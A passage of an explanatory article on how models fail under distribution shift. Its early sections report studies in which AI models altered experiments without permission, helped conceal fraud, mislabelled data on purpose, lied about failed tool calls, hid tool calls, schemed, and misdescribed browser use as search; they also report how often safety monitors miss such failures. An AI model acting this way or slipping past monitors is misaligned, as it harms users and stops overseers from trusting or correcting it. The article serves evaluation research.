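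The two studies are hard to compare directly because Kutasov and colleagues combined documents with training that also encouraged good behaviour, while Baines and colleagues deliberately made the later training ambiguous or contradictory. Baines and colleagues also caution that their methods may not represent current practice at frontier companies. Their results suggest that documents work best as a supplement to good demonstrations, which is also how Anthropic uses them.

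### The limits of Anthropic's evidence

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods are enough to align a frontier model. For instance, they don't expect the methods to prevent a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if reinforcement learning encourages it. Their tests cover particular scenarios, so a score of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't guarantee good behaviour in others. They ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, so they have no systematic evidence about how the effects change with model size.

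They also can't fully explain why some of the methods work, and note that other developers may get different results with other models and training systems. All the main results come from one company's models, training data and tests. Outside replication would be especially useful for the comparison between advice and matched scenarios, because that comparison rests on a few datasets that differ in prompts, responses and size.

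After models had improved on the original blackmail problem, researchers found new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models from several companies altered an experiment without permission, helped a user conceal fraud or deliberately mislabelled data. Claude models released after the change in safety training sometimes stopped or altered the experiment too, though they told the team. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and ran each model only 20 times, so their results don't show how common such behaviour is in use, but they do show that a good score on the old scenarios left other problems undetected.

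### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

If safety training can't cover every situation, a developer can add a monitor, a second model that flags unsafe conversations. But monitors also learn from training data, and can miss failures unlike those they learned to recognise. This is hard to measure with existing monitors because their developers have already trained them on vast safety datasets.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained monitors on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They set each monitor to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in its training data. Their monitor based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but an average of only 31% across the seven excluded kinds. (The published average of 39% also includes the familiar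 kind.) The monitor caught almost none of the conversations in which an agent lied about a failed tool call, hid a tool call or wrote insecure code.

A larger monitor helped somewhat. The average across the seven kinds rose from 21% with 2 billion parameters to 31% with 9 billion and 33% with 27 billion. Adding two detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is, whether or not it looks unsafe, raised the 9-billion-parameter monitor's average to 39%.

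But unusual conversations are often harmless. With one of these detectors, the monitor flagged 98% of safe conversations in Swahili, a language missing from the detector's training data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to that data cut the rate to 8%. A developer can therefore remove most false alarms of this kind with a few examples, but only after noticing them.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether more diverse training data would help with failures that the data still didn't cover. This is difficult to test because the added data may help only because it resembles the test cases. For example, a monitor trained on hidden tool calls gets better at detecting lies about failed tool calls, partly because both involve tools.

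To account for this, they trained several monitors, each on the original data plus one additional kind of failure. For each test kind, they counted a conversation as caught if any of the six monitors trained on the other kinds flagged it. They compared this with a single monitor trained on all six kinds. Both methods benefit from any similarity between the training and test failures, so a higher score for the single monitor would suggest that learning from several kinds together helps beyond that similarity. The table shows the share of conversations caught with Gemma 2 9B.

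| Unfamiliar failure | Original monitor | Any of six monitors, each with one added kind | One monitor with all six added kinds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Hidden tool calls | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37% | 58% | 82% |
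| Extreme flattery | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 91% | 89% |

Training on all six kinds together helped substantially with scheming and hidden tool calls, but little or not at all with the others. The gain on scheming appeared in all six base models tested. The gain on hidden tool calls was less consistent and disappeared in the two larger Qwen models. The single monitor did worse than the group on attempts to control the user in every case.

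The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single monitor. Six monitors that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, which gives the group more chances to catch an unsafe one. A tie therefore still suggests that diverse training helps somewhat. Feng and colleagues seem right that developers shouldn't rely on diversity alone, especially since even the monitor with the most varied training caught only 2% of the insecure code.

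The broader training was still worthwhile overall, raising the average across the seven kinds from 31% to 52%, while the group of six monitors reached 47%. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from the added failures resembling the test failures. A developer who can anticipate something close to a future failure has good reason to include it in training.

### Tests built from real usage

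Developers can match tests, as well as training data, to deployment inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with conversations from users who allow such use of their data. The researchers remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next response, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release.

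OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simulation that used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had provoked bad responses before, in 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. The simulation's median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

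For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not clearly beat a much simpler forecast that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but no better on the researchers' overall measure. It was more useful when behaviour changed, with smaller errors than the simpler forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

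The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond in the simulation to messages that users had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. The change in users' messages between releases accounted for at most about a 2.5-fold error. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved.

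Realistic user messages are not enough if the rest of the input is unrealistic. This matters most for agents, whose work may depend on hundreds of tool results. Testing an unreleased model with real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

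The simulations became hard to distinguish from real sessions when the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. A model comparing the two picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this access, it did so 11.6% of the time.

Tests built from real conversations also reduce the risk that a model will behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

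Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI conversations. Closer matching improved the forecasts, but the older chats were still informative.

Simulated deployment is poorly suited to rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still uses adversarial tests for rare but severe risks. Old conversations may also not show what happens when a new model gets new tools or people start using it differently. For problems that appear only after release, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using a reasoning model to find and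 diagnose failures from users' responses.

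## Finding which remedy a failure calls for

A deployed model can start making more mistakes for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Adding night photographs to the training data won't correct outdated labels, and collecting new labels is wasteful if the problem is that two hospitals fill in the same field of a patient record differently. Before choosing a remedy, an engineer can measure how much of the increase in error comes from a changed mix of inputs.

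### Splitting an increase in error

In the earlier street-photograph example, the classifier mislabelled 4% of day photographs and 20% of night ones. Raising the share of night photographs from 5% to 50% therefore increased its predicted error rate from 4.8% to 12%. Suppose the engineer labels a sample of deployment photographs and finds an error rate of 17%. The new mix explains 7.2 points of the 12.2-point increase, and the other 5 points have another cause.

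Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the training and deployment inputs, and let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the model's average error on input x in training conditions and in deployment:

E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The first part is the effect of changing only the mix of inputs, and the second is the effect of changing only the relation between inputs and answers. In the example, where x records only whether it was day or night, the first part is 12 − 4.8 = 7.2 and the second is 17 − 12 = 5.

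The second part is reliable only if the engineer has enough labelled photographs. With 200, the 95% confidence interval around 17% runs from about 12% to 22%, so chance could almost explain the extra errors. With 500, it runs from about 14% to 20%.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the error rate is still 4% by day but has risen to 30% at night. If the engineer changes the night error rate first and the mix second, overall error goes from 4.8% to 5.3% and then to 17%. In this order, the mix accounts for 11.7 points and the higher night error rate for 0.5. Both calculations are correct. A higher night error rate raises overall error more when there are more night photographs, and the order of the steps determines which cause that combined effect is counted under.

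Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid comparing error rates on inputs that one of the two sources hardly contains. They define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an input in training and deployment, its shared weight is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). They estimate these weights with a classifier that tells the two sources apart, as engineers do for importance weighting, and then split the increase in error into three terms:

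- The first term is the change from the training mix to the shared mix, at the old error rates. It is large if deployment contains more of the inputs that were already hard in training. Reweighting the existing data may then be enough.
- The second is the change in error on the shared mix. It is large if the same inputs now have different answers, which calls for new labels or an extra input variable.
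- The third is the change from the shared mix to the deployment mix, at the new error rates. It is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

For the photographs, the shared mix is about 88% day and 12% night, and the three terms are 1.15, 1.22 and 9.83 points. Most of the increase is now attributed to poor performance on a condition that was rare in training, although the night error rate also rose by half. An engineer should therefore check the error rate in each group as well as the three terms.

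Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using random forests (combinations of many decision trees) to predict whether people had jobs. When they trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population, the third term was the largest. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a second test, the training data included every age but over-represented young people. The first term was larger this time, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting might work less well for large neural networks, because the effect of the weights fades in them but not in random forests.

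The method can also help explain why a remedy failed. One popular technique trains a network so that its internal features look the same for old and new inputs. Cai and colleagues tested it on satellite photographs, using those from before 2013 as the old inputs and those from 2016 onwards as the new ones. The technique reduced the loss from a changed mix of features, but the relation between features and answers became less stable, and overall accuracy on the new photographs did not improve. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the technique seems to have lowered the divergence d but raised λ.

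### Hidden changes that look like new answers

The 5 unexplained points in the example could arise without any correct answer changing. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of night photographs of lit streets and 35% of those of unlit streets. If unlit streets make up 40% of the night photographs in training and 80% in deployment, the night error rate rises from 20% to 30%, even though the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of street. If the engineer recorded the lighting as well as the time of day, the change in the mix of photographs would explain the 5 points too.

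In this case the classifier can at least see the lighting in the picture. A model that works from records can't see a variable that nobody recorded. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain how such a variable, u, can produce what looks like concept shift. The relation between recorded inputs and answers is an average over its possible values:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, u) × P(u|x)

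Even if P(y|x, u) never changes, P(y|x) will usually change when some values of u become more common.

Cai and colleagues built a case of this kind by leaving education out of their employment data. A model trained on West Virginia was right 70% of the time there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a change in the relation between inputs and answers. After they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, it was right 70% of the time in Maryland, without any training examples from that state.

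A change in how people record a variable can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients, and by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. Their tests linked both kinds of shift to the number of emergency visits, and the researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. They corrected the extraction, which was less work than any of the three remedies would have been. After that, changes in the inputs no longer caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any group the test found.

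### Which kind of change is more common

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' method to census and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of places or years, one for training and one for deployment, where accuracy fell by more than 8 points from the first to the second. In 87% of the pairs (the paper's introduction gives 80%), a change in the relation between inputs and answers accounted for more than half of the drop. The table shows some of the cases they studied most closely.

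| Prediction | Training data | Deployment data | Accuracy lost | Share from changed relation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Severe traffic accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
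| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers created the last case by changing the proportions of each age group. The other four are natural shifts.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain why changed relations are so common in tabular data. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to name the object in it, whereas nine columns of census data leave out most of what determines a person's income. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to image classifiers or language models.

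The census results also limit the use of effective robustness, which needs a reliable trend to compare against. In the five natural-shift cases with the largest share of changed relations, accuracy in the training place only weakly predicted accuracy in the new one. A straight line fitted to the two accuracies explained 19% of the variation between models for California and Puerto Rico, compared with 84% for the artificial change in age.

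To find a remedy for Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place and looked for people on whom the models disagreed. Many were college-educated and had business, legal or educational jobs. The researchers guessed that language mattered, and adding each person's English proficiency to the data reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a missing variable that explains one failure may be irrelevant to another.

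They also added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data. Examples from the group where the models disagreed helped more than a random selection, and special training methods were less useful. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version last revised in 2025, compared 45 methods on 172 pairs from eight datasets. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and changed relations were still the most common kind of shift.

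### Answers that change over time

The answers don't always change over time. In the insurance case, accuracy fell by 6.4 points over seven years, but most of the drop came from a change in the population, so matching the training data to the newer population would be a sensible first remedy.

Matching inputs doesn't help when the correct answers to those inputs have changed. Suppose a government changes who qualifies for a benefit, and a dataset contains 90,000 applications from before the change and 10,000 from after it. Applicants with a certain income used to qualify and no longer do. If the applications don't include a date, a model will learn that such applicants have a 90% chance of qualifying. A larger model or ten times as much data in the same proportions would only bring its estimate closer to 90%, when the right figure is now zero.

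Adding the date as an input keeps the old applications useful for rules that haven't changed, but the model still needs some new labels to learn the new rule. Language models have the same difficulty with events that happened after their developers collected the training text. More parameters may help a model remember the old text, but they can't supply a fact that isn't in it. Newer training text or a current document in the prompt can supply that fact.

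The experiments on tabular data by Rubachev and colleagues provide indirect evidence about network size. Larger networks gained little on later data, but the study didn't separate the effects of changed answers from those of changed inputs.

### Misleading correlations

A model can also learn a misleading relation when its inputs omit a variable that affects the outcome. Suppose doctors give patients with a mild illness 1, 2 or 3 units of a drug, and the patients score 11, 12 and 13 on a recovery test. Severely ill patients receive 6, 7 or 8 units and score 6, 7 and 8. Within each group, scores rise by one point per unit. But a straight line fitted to all six results falls by about 0.8 points per unit, so a model without data on severity will predict that the drug does harm.

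This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Adding more patients treated in the same way would only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. Matching the training data to the deployment sample wouldn't help either if that sample had the same link between illness and dose. The model needs data in which mildly and severely ill patients receive the same range of doses, or a record of how ill each patient is.

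Reddy and colleagues simulated a similar problem. Training methods designed to find relations that hold in every environment learned the wrong direction, much like ordinary training. Using summary statistics about each environment, such as the average of its inputs, recovered the right direction. Adding a variable related to the hidden one improved predictions further.

Classifiers that learn misleading clues may need retraining only in their last layer. In experiments with colours and shapes, Uselis and colleagues trained a new classifier on a network's existing internal features, using balanced examples of every combination. It was right almost every time when the network's original training had covered a moderate share of the combinations. Because the new classifier was also trained on the combinations the network had missed, this isn't evidence that it would handle further unfamiliar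 ones.

Larger language models depend somewhat less on such clues. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two older model families on 128 examples from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on HANS, which is designed to expose models that rely on superficial clues. As the OPT models grew from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 82% to 89% on MNLI and from 52% to 59% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. OLMo 2 scored 53% on HANS with 7 billion parameters, 51% with 13 billion and 62% with 32 billion. Scores for the largest models varied by 6 or 7 points between runs, so the gains from size are uncertain, and even the largest models were far from reliable.

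### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Importance weighting assumes that deployment inputs have some fixed distribution. An adversary instead searches for inputs on which the model fails, and keeps searching after the developer fixes the earlier failures. The average error rate is then a poor measure of the risk.

Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 of the harmful messages an attacker might try. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer trains the filter on earlier attacks and cuts the miss rate to one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%, but 10,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. A skilled attacker would learn from each failure and need fewer attempts. Training on known attacks therefore makes a successful attack take more attempts but doesn't rule it out. The developer has to repeat the training as attacks change,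 and can limit attempts or have people review high-risk requests to protect against attacks the filter still misses.

Boglioni and colleagues' results include a mild version of this problem. ANLI, another of their test sets, contains sentence pairs that people wrote over several rounds to fool models older than the ones tested here. OPT models of every size scored between 49% and 53%, close to guessing, although the largest scored 89% on ordinary pairs. The largest OLMo 2 model did better, at 68%, but new pairs written to fool OLMo 2 itself would probably be harder for it.

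### Conditions nobody anticipated

A developer can't collect examples of a condition that nobody has thought of, but the model could abstain when it is unsure, either by passing the input to a person or by taking a safe default action. Suppose the street-photograph classifier sends people the 20% of photographs it is least confident about, and these contain half of its mistakes. Its error rate falls from 17% on all the photographs to 8.5 / 80, or 10.6%, on those it still labels, but people have to label the other fifth.

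Many systems use an OOD detector to decide when to abstain. One common type flags an input if the classifier's highest probability for any answer is low. Another compares the network's internal features for the input with those for the training data, and flags the input if they are far apart.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither test measures whether an input comes from a different source. Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other. But a picture of both a cat and a dog can make the classifier uncertain, even if such pictures were common in training.

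They found both kinds of mistake in practice. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The feature-based detector ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In tests on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, several confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the pictures from other sources.

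At those rates, most of the detector's warnings will be wrong if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 40 of them. It will also flag 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495. Only 40 of its 535 warnings, about 7%, will be right.

Li and colleagues examined several proposed improvements:

- Larger networks with broader pretraining did better, but slowly. Even for the largest one tested, a classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures couldn't fully separate the two, and detectors in use don't have that advantage.
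- Some developers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. With more familiar data the networks agree more, including on unfamiliar inputs, so the warning can become less useful as the dataset grows.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to the examples in it. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like the porcupines it knew.
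- Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual pictures improved most detection scores. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance, which the network should have been able to name.

Even a model that estimates how probable each input is in the training data, p(x), may miss inputs from another source, because detection depends on the ratio between an input's probability under that source and its probability in training. Suppose input A has a probability of 0.01 in training and 0.001 under the other source, and input B has 0.02 in training and 0.2 under the other source. B is more typical of the training data than A, yet if the two sources are equally common, B is ten times as likely to have come from the other source as from the training data. For conditions that nobody anticipated, the probability under the other source is unknown.

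Their criticism is convincing for objects outside the classifier's categories, where no available answer is right. It matters less when a familiar object looks different. An engineer deciding when a classifier should abstain mainly wants to know whether its answer will be wrong, not where the picture came from, and has no reason to make it abstain when it confidently and correctly recognises a bus at night. In one of Li and colleagues' own tests, a language model trained on MNLI accepted more than 90% of the sentence pairs in SNLI as familiar, which counts as a failure of detection. But SNLI uses the same kind of question, so accepting those pairs could be right if the model answers them well.

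It would also help to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions without labelling anything. One method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If 75% of the new inputs are above the same threshold, the method predicts 75% accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods did well on artificially corrupted pictures but generally failed on natural shifts. For now, a few hundred labelled deployment examples are a safer basis than the model's confidence for deciding whether to use it.

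### Failure types and the three remedies

The table applies the three remedies to each type of failure. "Argument" marks a judgement based on reasoning rather than an experiment. Scale means a larger model, or more data from the same sources. The row on longer problems is based on the looped-transformer experiments.

| Failure | Matching the training data | Scale | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
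| A condition becomes more common than in training | Helps: reweighting by age raised accuracy from 69% to 80% | Helps partly: accuracy on a concept rises with the logarithm of its number of examples | Helps partly if the design suits the condition (argument) |
| A condition is absent from training | Helps if someone can collect it: adding older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73% | Does not help much alone: more photographs didn't make up for missing drawings and other renditions | Helps partly: a light-insensitive layer added 11 points at night |
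| The inputs lack an important variable | Helps partly with new labels; adding the variable cut one loss from 10.3 points to 2.1 | Does not help: the information is missing (argument) | Does not help, for the same reason (argument) |
| Correct answers change over time | Does not help without new labels (argument) | Does not help: larger tabular networks gained little on later data, which is indirect evidence | Does not help without new labels (argument) |
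| The model relies on a misleading correlation | Helps if the new data break the correlation: a new classifier trained on every combination was almost always right | Helps partly: OPT rose from 52% to 59% on HANS | Helps partly if the design removes a known misleading clue (argument) |
| An adversary chooses the inputs | Helps partly, until the attacks change (argument) | Helps partly: the largest OLMo 2 model reached 68% on ANLI, but OPT stayed near 50% | Does not help alone: an attacker can search for weaknesses in any design (argument) |
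| Nobody anticipated the condition | Does not help, but broad coverage helps partly: robots trained in about 100 homes coped with new ones | Helps partly: a larger safety monitor caught 33% of unfamiliar failures, compared with 21% | Helps partly: a transformer drove successfully in 57% of unfamiliar tests, compared with 40% for a convolutional network |
| Problems are longer than any in training | Helps partly: an ordinary transformer may be unable to learn the longer examples | Does not help: ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers didn't go beyond their training length | Helps: extra loops took one network from 16 steps to 24 |
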